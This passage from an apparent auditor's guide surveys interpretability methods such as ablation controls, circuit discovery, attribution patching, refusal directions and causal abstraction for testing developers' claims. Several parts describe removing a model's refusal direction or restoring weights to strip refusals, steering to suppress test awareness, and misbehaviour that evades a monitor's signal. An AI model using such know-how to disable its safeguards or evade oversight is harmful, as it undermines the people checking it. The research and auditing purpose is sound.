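Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural range. Some of this divergence is harmless because later layers may give the same output anyway, but the researchers also built a small network in which divergence leads to a wrong conclusion.

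In that network, the score is the sum of three units, and a positive score means "class A". Natural inputs from class A activate unit 1 or unit 2 but never unit 3, and inputs from class B activate none of them. The researchers took an activation from class B and added the average difference between the classes. The score rose from 0 to 0.5, but units 1 and 2 stayed at zero and the whole score came from unit 3, which no natural input activates. The intervention therefore produced the "class A" output without using the network's normal way of recognising class A, which can't be seen from the score alone. Ablation carries the same risk, because a replacement value may damage the output by activating a part of the network that plays no role in the behaviour.

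The effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produced "class A" in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, where the network would not normally have chosen the third class.

Their proposed correction applies to interventions that researchers train, such as those that learn which part of an activation to swap. They collect natural activations that already have the properties the swap should produce, average them, and penalise the intervention for producing activations far from that average. In a small synthetic task, training with this penalty instead of the usual objective cut the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the swaps still produced the predicted output more than 99 per cent of the time. Adding the penalty to the usual objective also brought altered activations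 closer to natural ones in a language model with 7 billion parameters, without making the swaps less accurate.

Grant and colleagues do not consider the problem solved. The penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, it may leave a hidden route, and they have no general test for which divergences matter. The penalty also does not help with zero or mean ablation, which involve no training. The researchers recommend repeating any intervention in different contexts and reporting how far it moved the activations from their natural range.

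### Comparing with an equally large disturbance

An auditor can estimate how much of the damage comes from the disturbance alone by making another disturbance of the same size in the same place. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this with a family of image classifiers. MambaVision combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence step by step. The test has three steps:

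1. Replace a block's output with its average and record how much accuracy falls. This replacement amounts to adding a certain vector to the residual stream.
2. Shuffle the numbers in that vector and add the shuffled version instead. It has the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.
3. Repeat step 2 with ten different shuffles and compare the average damage with the real ablation's.

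On 50,000 images, the smallest model, MambaVision-T, gave these results:

| What the researchers ablated | Accuracy lost in the real ablation (percentage points) | Accuracy lost with shuffled vectors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block L2B4 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Attention block L3B3 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.58 | 7.81 |

Ablating L2B4 did more damage than ablating any other single block, so it would have ranked as the most important block in an ordinary ablation study. But shuffled vectors did slightly more damage, which suggests that the network is sensitive to any large disturbance at that point. Across all 12 blocks, real ablations did 0.016 points less damage on average than shuffled ones, well within the 0.10 points that the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as negligible. L3B3 was the only block where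 the real ablation did reliably more damage than the shuffled ones.

To check that the test can detect a difference, Kousar and Zia also ran it on two image models that use only attention. Removing a block did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled vectors in one model and up to 1.0 point more in the other. Removing a block also reduces accuracy much more in these models, which leaves more room for a difference. As a share of the total damage, the part that depended on a block's content was about as large in MambaVision-T as in one of the two models, and much smaller than in the other. The study therefore does not show that MambaVision's blocks compute nothing useful. Removing all six attention blocks together did 6.96 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each alone, far more than shuffled vectors could explain.

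The control can mislead too. In the first layer of one attention-only model, shuffled vectors lowered performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4, perhaps because shuffling moved large values into positions that normally hold small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore also flipped the signs of randomly chosen numbers in the vector, which keeps each magnitude in its original position, and reached the same conclusion about MambaVision. The results depended on the number of shuffles as well. In the largest MambaVision model, the damage at three blocks seemed content-specific with one shuffle but not with ten.

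The study covers one family of mixed image models, so its numbers do not carry over to language models. Its method should still work on them, since it requires only write access and one extra run per shuffle.

### Random components and unrelated abilities

An auditor should also remove the same number of random components and compare the damage. Huang made this comparison on a task in which GPT-2 small reads four words, then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth. Huang used half of the examples to pick the five heads whose removal did the most damage and the other half to test them. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five did as much damage.

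Random components used as controls should come from depths similar to those of the components being tested. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing six random layers gave widely varying results because some draws included critical early layers.

Damage also has to be specific to the behaviour. A component that every task needs will look important for any task an auditor tests. Huang compared how much the same five heads mattered for copying and for addition. They mattered more for copying, by 0.139, but about 8 per cent of random sets showed a gap at least that large. In a larger, preplanned repeat, the gap shrank to 0.056, and about 27 per cent of random sets matched it. The five heads clearly helped with copying, but the experiment did not show that they were specialised for it.

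Huang used log-probability rather than accuracy for that comparison because it can register changes in the model's confidence even when its answers stay the same. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. It got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right, and could become much less confident in those answers without changing them.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) proposes that removing features linked to grammatical errors should affect faulty sentences more than removing the same number of random features does, and should leave correct sentences almost unchanged. An auditor could adapt these conditions to a component that supposedly drives refusals, for example by checking that the model still answers harmless questions fluently and correctly without it.

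### Changing the dose

Ablation usually compares only two states, with and without the component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that experimenters should change a signal in steps, because zero and mean ablation may change it by an unknown amount. They studied models that judge statements as true or false, and defined the dose as

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

where a is a neuron's normal activation on one statement, m is the midpoint between that and its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and v is the value the experimenter puts in. A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the neuron's information about the answer, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite answer.

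Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, with a neutral value of 4. On the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of (0 − 4) / (5 − 4), or −4. This pushes the neuron four times as far towards "false" as the false statement would, instead of removing the information.

Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the true-or-false judgement in four language models. As they lowered the dose from 1 to −1, the contributions of 68 out of 81 later neurons and similar units changed roughly linearly. Most of these had opposed the main signal, and opposed it less as it weakened. The researchers conclude that self-repair happens because existing opposition weakens, rather than because a dormant backup switches on. However, Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely, and most of the new evidence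 comes from one task with one-word answers.

If a behaviour weakens steadily as an auditor changes a component within its normal range, the component probably contributes to that behaviour in ordinary use. If the behaviour breaks only at extreme values, the disturbance from the intervention is a more likely cause. A sudden drop within the normal range is harder to interpret, because some real mechanisms have thresholds.

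### What an auditor may conclude

If the behaviour survives ablation, the auditor can conclude that the model did not need the component on the prompts tested, with the replacement value used. To conclude that the component plays no part in the behaviour, the auditor would also have to check for backup components that take over when it is removed, and show that the same test can detect a component known to matter.

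A developer may claim that a monitor reads the signal driving some misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour continues after an auditor removes that signal, the claim may still be true of ordinary runs, because a backup component may take over only after the ablation. The auditor can report that the model is able to misbehave without the signal the monitor reads, which is a weakness in the safeguard even if the claim is true.

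The auditor may say that the model relies on a component for a behaviour on the tested prompts if ablating the component breaks that behaviour and the damage passes three comparisons. It should clearly exceed the damage from equally large disturbances, the damage from ablating random components at similar depths, and the damage that the same ablation does to unrelated tasks. This does not establish what the component computes, because it might produce the behaviour itself or only pass on information that other components need.

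## Finding and testing a whole circuit

To explain how a model produces an answer, researchers need to know how its important components work together. Tests on single heads can show that L8H6 and L9H9 both matter when GPT-2 small chooses "Mary", but not whether L8H6 works through L9H9 or separately. Researchers therefore also test the connections between components, called edges, and assemble the parts that matter into a circuit. With a circuit, a developer can make the stronger claim that these parts produce the behaviour and the rest of the model contributes little to it.

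### Testing one connection at a time

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuit that picks out "Mary". To test whether head A affects the answer through a later head B, an experimenter takes three steps:

1. Run the clean and counterfactual prompts and save every activation.
2. Run the clean prompt with A's output replaced by its counterfactual value and every other head held at its clean value. Record what B would have computed from this altered residual stream.
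3. Run the clean prompt again, give B the recorded value, let everything after B respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route from A to B through a third head. MLP outputs can still change in the second step, so a connection that looks direct may pass through an MLP. The experimenter measures A's direct effect on the answer by using the final residual stream in place of B.

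*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths. An auditor can then test a claim such as "the repeated name affects the answer only along these paths" by patching all the other paths. If the claim is right, the answer should not change.

### Automating the search

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, because each component can read what any earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output:

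1. Pick an edge leading into the current component, and replace what it carries with the value from the counterfactual prompt.
2. Measure how far the predictions have moved from the full model's.
3. If removing the edge increased that distance by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue until no edges remain to test.

With D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model's predictions, averaged over the prompts, ACDC removes an edge if

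D(circuit without the edge) − D(circuit with the edge) < τ

On the task of completing a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The resulting circuit included all five component types from the researchers' circuit.

The threshold limits how much each removal can add to the divergence, but not the total. If τ is 0.01, 1,000 removals that each add 0.005 would leave a divergence of 5. The order of the search can also matter, as Conmy and colleagues found in one case. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC may drop whichever it tests first and then have to keep the other. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with counterfactual ones but recovered the expected circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

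### Estimating every effect from a gradient

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests, which becomes very expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead, by assuming that the output responds to each activation in a straight line:

estimated effect = (gradient of M at a) · (a′ − a)

M is the metric, such as the logit difference, a is the component's activation in the run under study, and a′ is its replacement. The dot means multiplying each number's change by its gradient and adding the results. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to find a circuit this way, compared with the 2,016 runs of exact patching in the Mary and John example. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to edges.

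Attribution patching's estimate is inaccurate when the metric doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose the metric is the square of a single activation, and a patch changes that activation from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1, or 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching multiplies 2 by the change of 2 and gets 4.

Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient along the way from a to a′:

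estimated effect = (average gradient of M between a and a′) · (a′ − a)

In the example, the gradient rises steadily from 2 to 6, so its average is 4 and the estimate is 8, which is correct. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points, and each needs its own backward pass. The version for edges is EAP-IG, which the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends as the default.

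Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where the error comes from. If δ is the change in the activation and H holds the second derivatives of the metric, then

error = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

In the example, H is 2 and δ is 2, so the first term is 4, which is the missing half. In real models, most of the curvature comes from how later layers respond. That curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the component's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

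Zhang and Wang divide the size of the first term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1, as in the example, means the error may be as large as the estimate. They suggest screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those with high scores. The correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82 per cent. Integrated gradients, an alternative, take about 25 GPU-days per task in models of that size.

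A good estimate for each edge does not guarantee a good circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG on five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four largest, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges kept 2 to 15 per cent. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to be faithful. An auditor should therefore treat a gradient-based circuit as a list of candidates and test it with real interventions.

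### Faithful, complete and minimal

Researchers judge a proposed circuit by three main criteria. Let m be the average logit difference over a set of prompts.

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

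A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the model's behaviour by itself, and a completeness score of 0, because none of the behaviour remains when it is ablated. For example, suppose m is 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 with everything ablated, 3.1 with only the circuit intact and 0.3 with only the circuit ablated. The faithfulness is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9, and the completeness score is 0.8 / 4, or 0.2. The circuit alone produces 90% of the effect, but the rest of the model can still produce 20% without it.

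Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary edges. For each edge, the experimenter calculates

importance of an edge = average of |score of the circuit − score of the circuit without that edge|

An edge whose importance is close to zero should not be in the circuit.

None of these criteria measures whether a circuit is specific to its task. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measures this by removing the circuit and subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the task under study. An auditor would want this figure for any circuit a developer calls "the refusal circuit".

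### How much the scores depend on the method

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with small changes to the method:

- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of an average, lowered it.
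- Ablating at every token, instead of only where the circuit didn't specify a component, also lowered it.
- Averaging over more prompts to get the replacement values raised it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent. One of these ablated edges at specific tokens, which Miller and colleagues consider the closest match to what Wang and colleagues proposed. Seven earlier studies they reviewed all used different combinations.

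The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first (75 and 200) and then averaging gives 137.5 per cent. In the real circuit, scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can have a good average and still behave quite differently from the model on some prompts.

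Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. One of their test models computes what share of the letters so far are "x". An edge in it carries only the position of each letter, which is the same in every prompt of a given length. Zero ablation removes that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but the edge can be left out if its activations are replaced with those from another prompt, which preserve the information. When the researchers used the same type of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried could find it perfectly. An auditor should therefore choose the ablation, the tokens and the formula before seeing the developer's score.

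*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaces scores with statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each do better on about half of the prompts, within 10 percentage points. The independence test checks whether the model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to the full model's performance. The minimality test compares each edge in the circuit with edges from random paths that the researchers added to it.

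| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

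Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges, so the failures do not mean that the circuits are arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the first and 50 per cent from the second with little loss of faithfulness. A pass also needs some caution, because a circuit passes the first two tests when they detect no significant difference or dependence, and the researchers did not measure how often the tests miss one.

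### The benchmark and its current leader

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, lets researchers compare search methods on the same tasks. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks include the Mary and John task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks a model's components or edges, and the benchmark measures how faithful the resulting circuits are at several sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model upwards.

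Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) explain its two summary scores in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. In the 2025 competition, the best entries on the Mary and John task with GPT-2 had a CMD of 0.02, against 0.03 for EAP-IG and 0.75 for a random ranking. Combining several methods gave the best CPR on that task, 2.43.

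By September 2026, a method called MAttr led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that MAttr gives every component a score and picks a random circuit size at each training step. It mostly replaces the activations of components that rank too low to fit in a circuit of that size, then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. After thousands of steps, the scores form one ranking that yields circuits of every size.

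Circuits that matched the full model exactly at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means the circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that lower the score of the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that very high faithfulness at some sizes can compensate for poor faithfulness at others. They also note that large circuits dominate CPR, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25 because its circuits eventually include the whole model.

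In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that much of MAttr's faithfulness on GPT-2's Mary and John task was overshoot of this kind. Their method, JuntaLearner, beat MAttr's published circuits on CMD on the benchmark's public test data. It also beat them on how much damage removing a circuit did and how specific that damage was. Of the benchmark's two scores, CMD is the better guide for an auditor who wants to know what the model does.

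JuntaLearner tests groups of components and holds some later components at their normal values, so that backups can't hide a group's importance. When the researchers patched whole groups in GPT-2 small without holding later components fixed, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14. When they did hold them fixed, the main name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

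None of these scores compares a circuit in an ordinary language model with the true one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. InterpBench, a separate set of test models, avoids this problem because its transformers were trained to carry out known programs with known circuits.

### When many circuits pass the same test

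Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests could single out one explanation even with unlimited computing power. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit.

Researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every validation input. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value matched the unit's activations. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. Many of the interpretations contradict each other. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse". Both give the same answers,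 but through different intermediate steps.

The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each possible match with interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs, and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. The tests therefore could not establish which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

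As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Language models may have fewer possible explanations for each task because they learn many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations as they trained their networks on more tasks, up to four. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

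Another reply is to set a stricter standard for explanations. The 85 circuits only had to reproduce the right answers. A completeness test would also check whether the network can still compute XOR when a circuit is removed, and might exclude many of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, or to justify causally any part it omits. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they see no good reason to reject an explanation because it has one more unit than another.

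Different circuits may also be parts of the same mechanism. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used two methods to search for circuits in models with 7 and 12 billion parameters that were grading text. Of all the edges in either method's top 200, an average of 42 per cent were in both, far more than chance would produce. The paper attributes the edges that were not shared to redundancy, with several small circuits able to do the same job. If so, the shared edges are a safer basis for a claim than either full list.

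An explanation that isn't unique can still be useful if it correctly predicts what will happen when someone changes the model. A developer that says "disabling these heads stops the model from giving this kind of advice" needs only that prediction to hold, including on new prompts, even if disabling another set of heads would work as well. But a developer that says "the model refuses because it first works out whether the request is harmful" is describing the model's algorithm, and has to rule out other algorithms that fit the same results. If it can't, the auditor can accept the explanation's predictions without accepting that the model works that way.

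### Attribution graphs for production models

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs are too coarse to show individual steps of reasoning, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In 2025, Anthropic addressed these problems with attribution graphs, which show, for one prompt, which internal features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. Anthropic applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

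Anthropic first trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from millions of features that are mostly inactive on any given prompt and easier to interpret than neurons. The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add an error term at every layer, equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the replacement's. They also fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from that prompt. The replacement model then gives the same output as the original, and the influence of one feature on another becomes linear and easy to calculate.

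Adding the error terms makes the output match but does not explain the missing computation. An error term appears in the graph as a node with no inputs, so a reader can see that it influenced the answer but not what produced it. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attended to one token and not another.

In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggests that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model. The answer became "Sacramento", as expected from the graph. If the answer had not changed, the replacement model might have been reaching "Austin" by a route that the original model does not use.

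Anthropic reported that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the examples it published were successes. An auditor who receives such a graph from a developer should therefore ask how many prompts the developer tried and what happened on the others.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided the reconstruction errors by keeping the original neurons and replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones only when calculating gradients. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They also repeated the study of cities, states and capitals on the version of that model trained to follow instructions. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering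 them changed the answer. This method lets auditors examine a model's neurons without first training a replacement.

Researchers have increasingly automated the search for circuits, but explaining what a circuit's parts do still largely requires human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026).

An auditor may be able to test some developer claims without knowing what the relevant weights compute. Arora, Acharya and colleagues also used MAttr to find which weight changes in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were responsible for its refusals. Restoring 1 per cent of the weights to their values before instruction training removed the refusals while preserving the model's other abilities. That result would count against a claim that the model's refusals are hard to remove.

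## Intervening on concepts: directions, features and high-level variables

Developers usually make claims about concepts, such as harm, honesty or an applicant's sex, rather than about attention heads or MLP layers. A concept may involve many heads, each of which may also handle other concepts. To test such a claim, an auditor has to change the concept while leaving the rest of the activation alone. Most methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations.

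### Finding a direction and changing it

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare two sets of prompts that differ in the concept. In the invented shopping example, the auditor could write 200 prompts that open with "Our sponsor is Norvane" and 200 that open with "Our neighbour is Norvane", then average the activations at one layer and token over each set. Let μ₁ be the average for the sponsor prompts and μ₀ the average for the neighbour prompts. The difference in means is

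r = μ₁ − μ₀

Write r̂ for r divided by its own length. The dot product r̂ · x then gives the position of an activation x along the direction, and the auditor can change that position in three ways:

steering: x′ = x + αr

directional ablation: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

interchange: x′ = x + (r̂ · s − r̂ · x) r̂

Steering strengthens the concept if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. It can also suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Directional ablation, or projecting the direction out, sets the position of an activation x along the direction to zero. An interchange replaces x's position along the direction with that of s, an activation from another run, and leaves the rest of x unchanged.

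Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for the sponsor prompts and (2, 6) for the neighbour prompts. Then r is (3, −4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, −0.8). An activation of (4, 1) has a position of 1.6. Steering with an α of −1 changes it to (1, 5), while directional ablation changes it to (3.04, 2.28), which has a position of 0.

Zero is a poor neutral value here, as it can be when ablating a whole component. The average position is −3.6 for the neighbour prompts and 1.4 for the sponsor prompts, so the ablated activation is still closer to the sponsor average. If the model's advice stayed the same, the auditor might wrongly conclude that sponsorship does not influence it. Setting the position to −3.6 would be a better test.

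Like a probe, a difference in means can pick up anything else that separates the two sets of prompts, such as a more formal tone. Steering along r could then change the advice even if the model ignored sponsors.

### What the refusal direction shows

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that controlled refusal, which they computed from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they removed this direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

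This is strong evidence that the direction influences refusal, because the researchers changed it both ways and tested it on new prompts. But it does not show that the direction represents harm. A developer's claim that a model refuses because it recognises harm is about an earlier step.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different tokens. Even when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) suppressed the refusal, the model could still represent the request as harmful. To test the developer's claim, an auditor would therefore have to intervene on the harmfulness direction and see whether refusals change.

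Even when one direction works, there may be others. *Minionese* also cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every sort, including harmless ones. The proposed explanation is that all refusals share a core of features, while other features shape the style of each kind. An auditor who removes "the refusal direction" may therefore leave other parts of the mechanism in place.

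### Features from a sparse autoencoder

To use a difference in means, an auditor must already know which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought of. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them each time:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction in the dictionary, and each f is that feature's strength on the current input. Most of the strengths are zero. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

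To change feature i from strength fᵢ to g, an auditor adds (g − fᵢ)dᵢ to the original activation. This keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which would be lost if the auditor replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction. Grant and colleagues point out that some published experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15, which may take activations far from their natural range.

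Sparse autoencoder features have done poorly as targets when researchers already know the concept they want to change. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has a track for locating a concept and changing it by intervention. *MIB* (2025) reports that autoencoder features were generally no better than individual neurons on this track. Distributed alignment search did best, but it was also the only method that learned its directions from the algorithm under test. An auditor with a specific concept in mind should therefore start with contrasting prompts or distributed alignment search, and use autoencoder features mainly to look for concepts that the developer did not mention.

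### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction gives an exact meaning to claims about the steps a model follows. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing any step of the algorithm gives the same result as making the matching change in the network.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, as Geiger and colleagues did with the network that adds three numbers, copying an intermediate value from the run on a source input into the run on a base input. The score is

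interchange-intervention accuracy = swaps where the outputs match / all swaps

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a certain activation holds the sum of the first two numbers or the sum of the last two. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts after a swap, with invented outputs for the network:

| Base | Source | Prediction if it holds the first two | Prediction if it holds the last two | Network's output |
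|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 | 12 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 9 | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 | 12 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 7, 1, 5 | 7 + 1 + 2 = 10 | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 | 10 |
| 3, 1, 8 | 2, 6, 4 | 2 + 6 + 8 = 16 | 3 + 6 + 4 = 13 | 15 |

The accuracy is 75 per cent for the first two numbers and 25 per cent for the last two. The swap between 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 supports both hypotheses, so it can't show which is right. A developer could report high accuracy by using mostly swaps of this kind, so an auditor should check how many of the swaps distinguish the claimed algorithm from the alternatives.

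The right algorithm may also depend on the layer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares five hypotheses across the layers of a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers. One is that the layer has not added anything yet, three are that it has added a particular pair, and the last is that it has added all three numbers.

### Learning where a variable is

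Early tests of causal abstraction assumed that each step of an algorithm has its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, showed how this can fail. Their example is a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs, p and q, are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units hold

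unit 1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

unit 2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and the output is "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The network is always right. Now take a base input where only q is true and a source input where both are. Copying p from the source should change the answer to "true". But copying unit 1 gives values of 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the answer is still "false".

The swap fails because each unit mixes p and q. Rotating the pair of values by 20 degrees produces two new coordinates that equal p and q exactly. If the researcher swaps the coordinate for p and rotates back, the units hold 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

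Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation:

1. The researcher states an algorithm, picks one of its variables, and chooses a place in the network and a number of coordinates.
2. The program runs the base and source inputs, rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back.
3. It compares the network's output with the algorithm's answer and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent. The network's own weights never change.
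4. After training, the researcher measures the interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs.

A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates the variable needs.

In one test, a network had to determine whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS reached 100 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that first checks each pair and then compares the results. It also reached 100 per cent on a language model that judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But closer analysis showed that the apparent representation of the relation between the words was actually two representations, one of each word. Even a perfect score may therefore not show whether a model has already computed something at a given point or only holds the information needed to compute it.

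### Testing every step of a written hypothesis

DAS usually tests one or two variables of an algorithm. Causal scrubbing, introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), tests a whole written explanation at once, including its claims about what does not matter.

Suppose a network reads three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. If this is right, A should do the same thing for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), since both start with a number above 3. The researcher can therefore swap A's activation between them without harming the answer, and can take C's activation from any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, making random swaps wherever the explanation permits them, and the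 network's performance falls less when the explanation is better.

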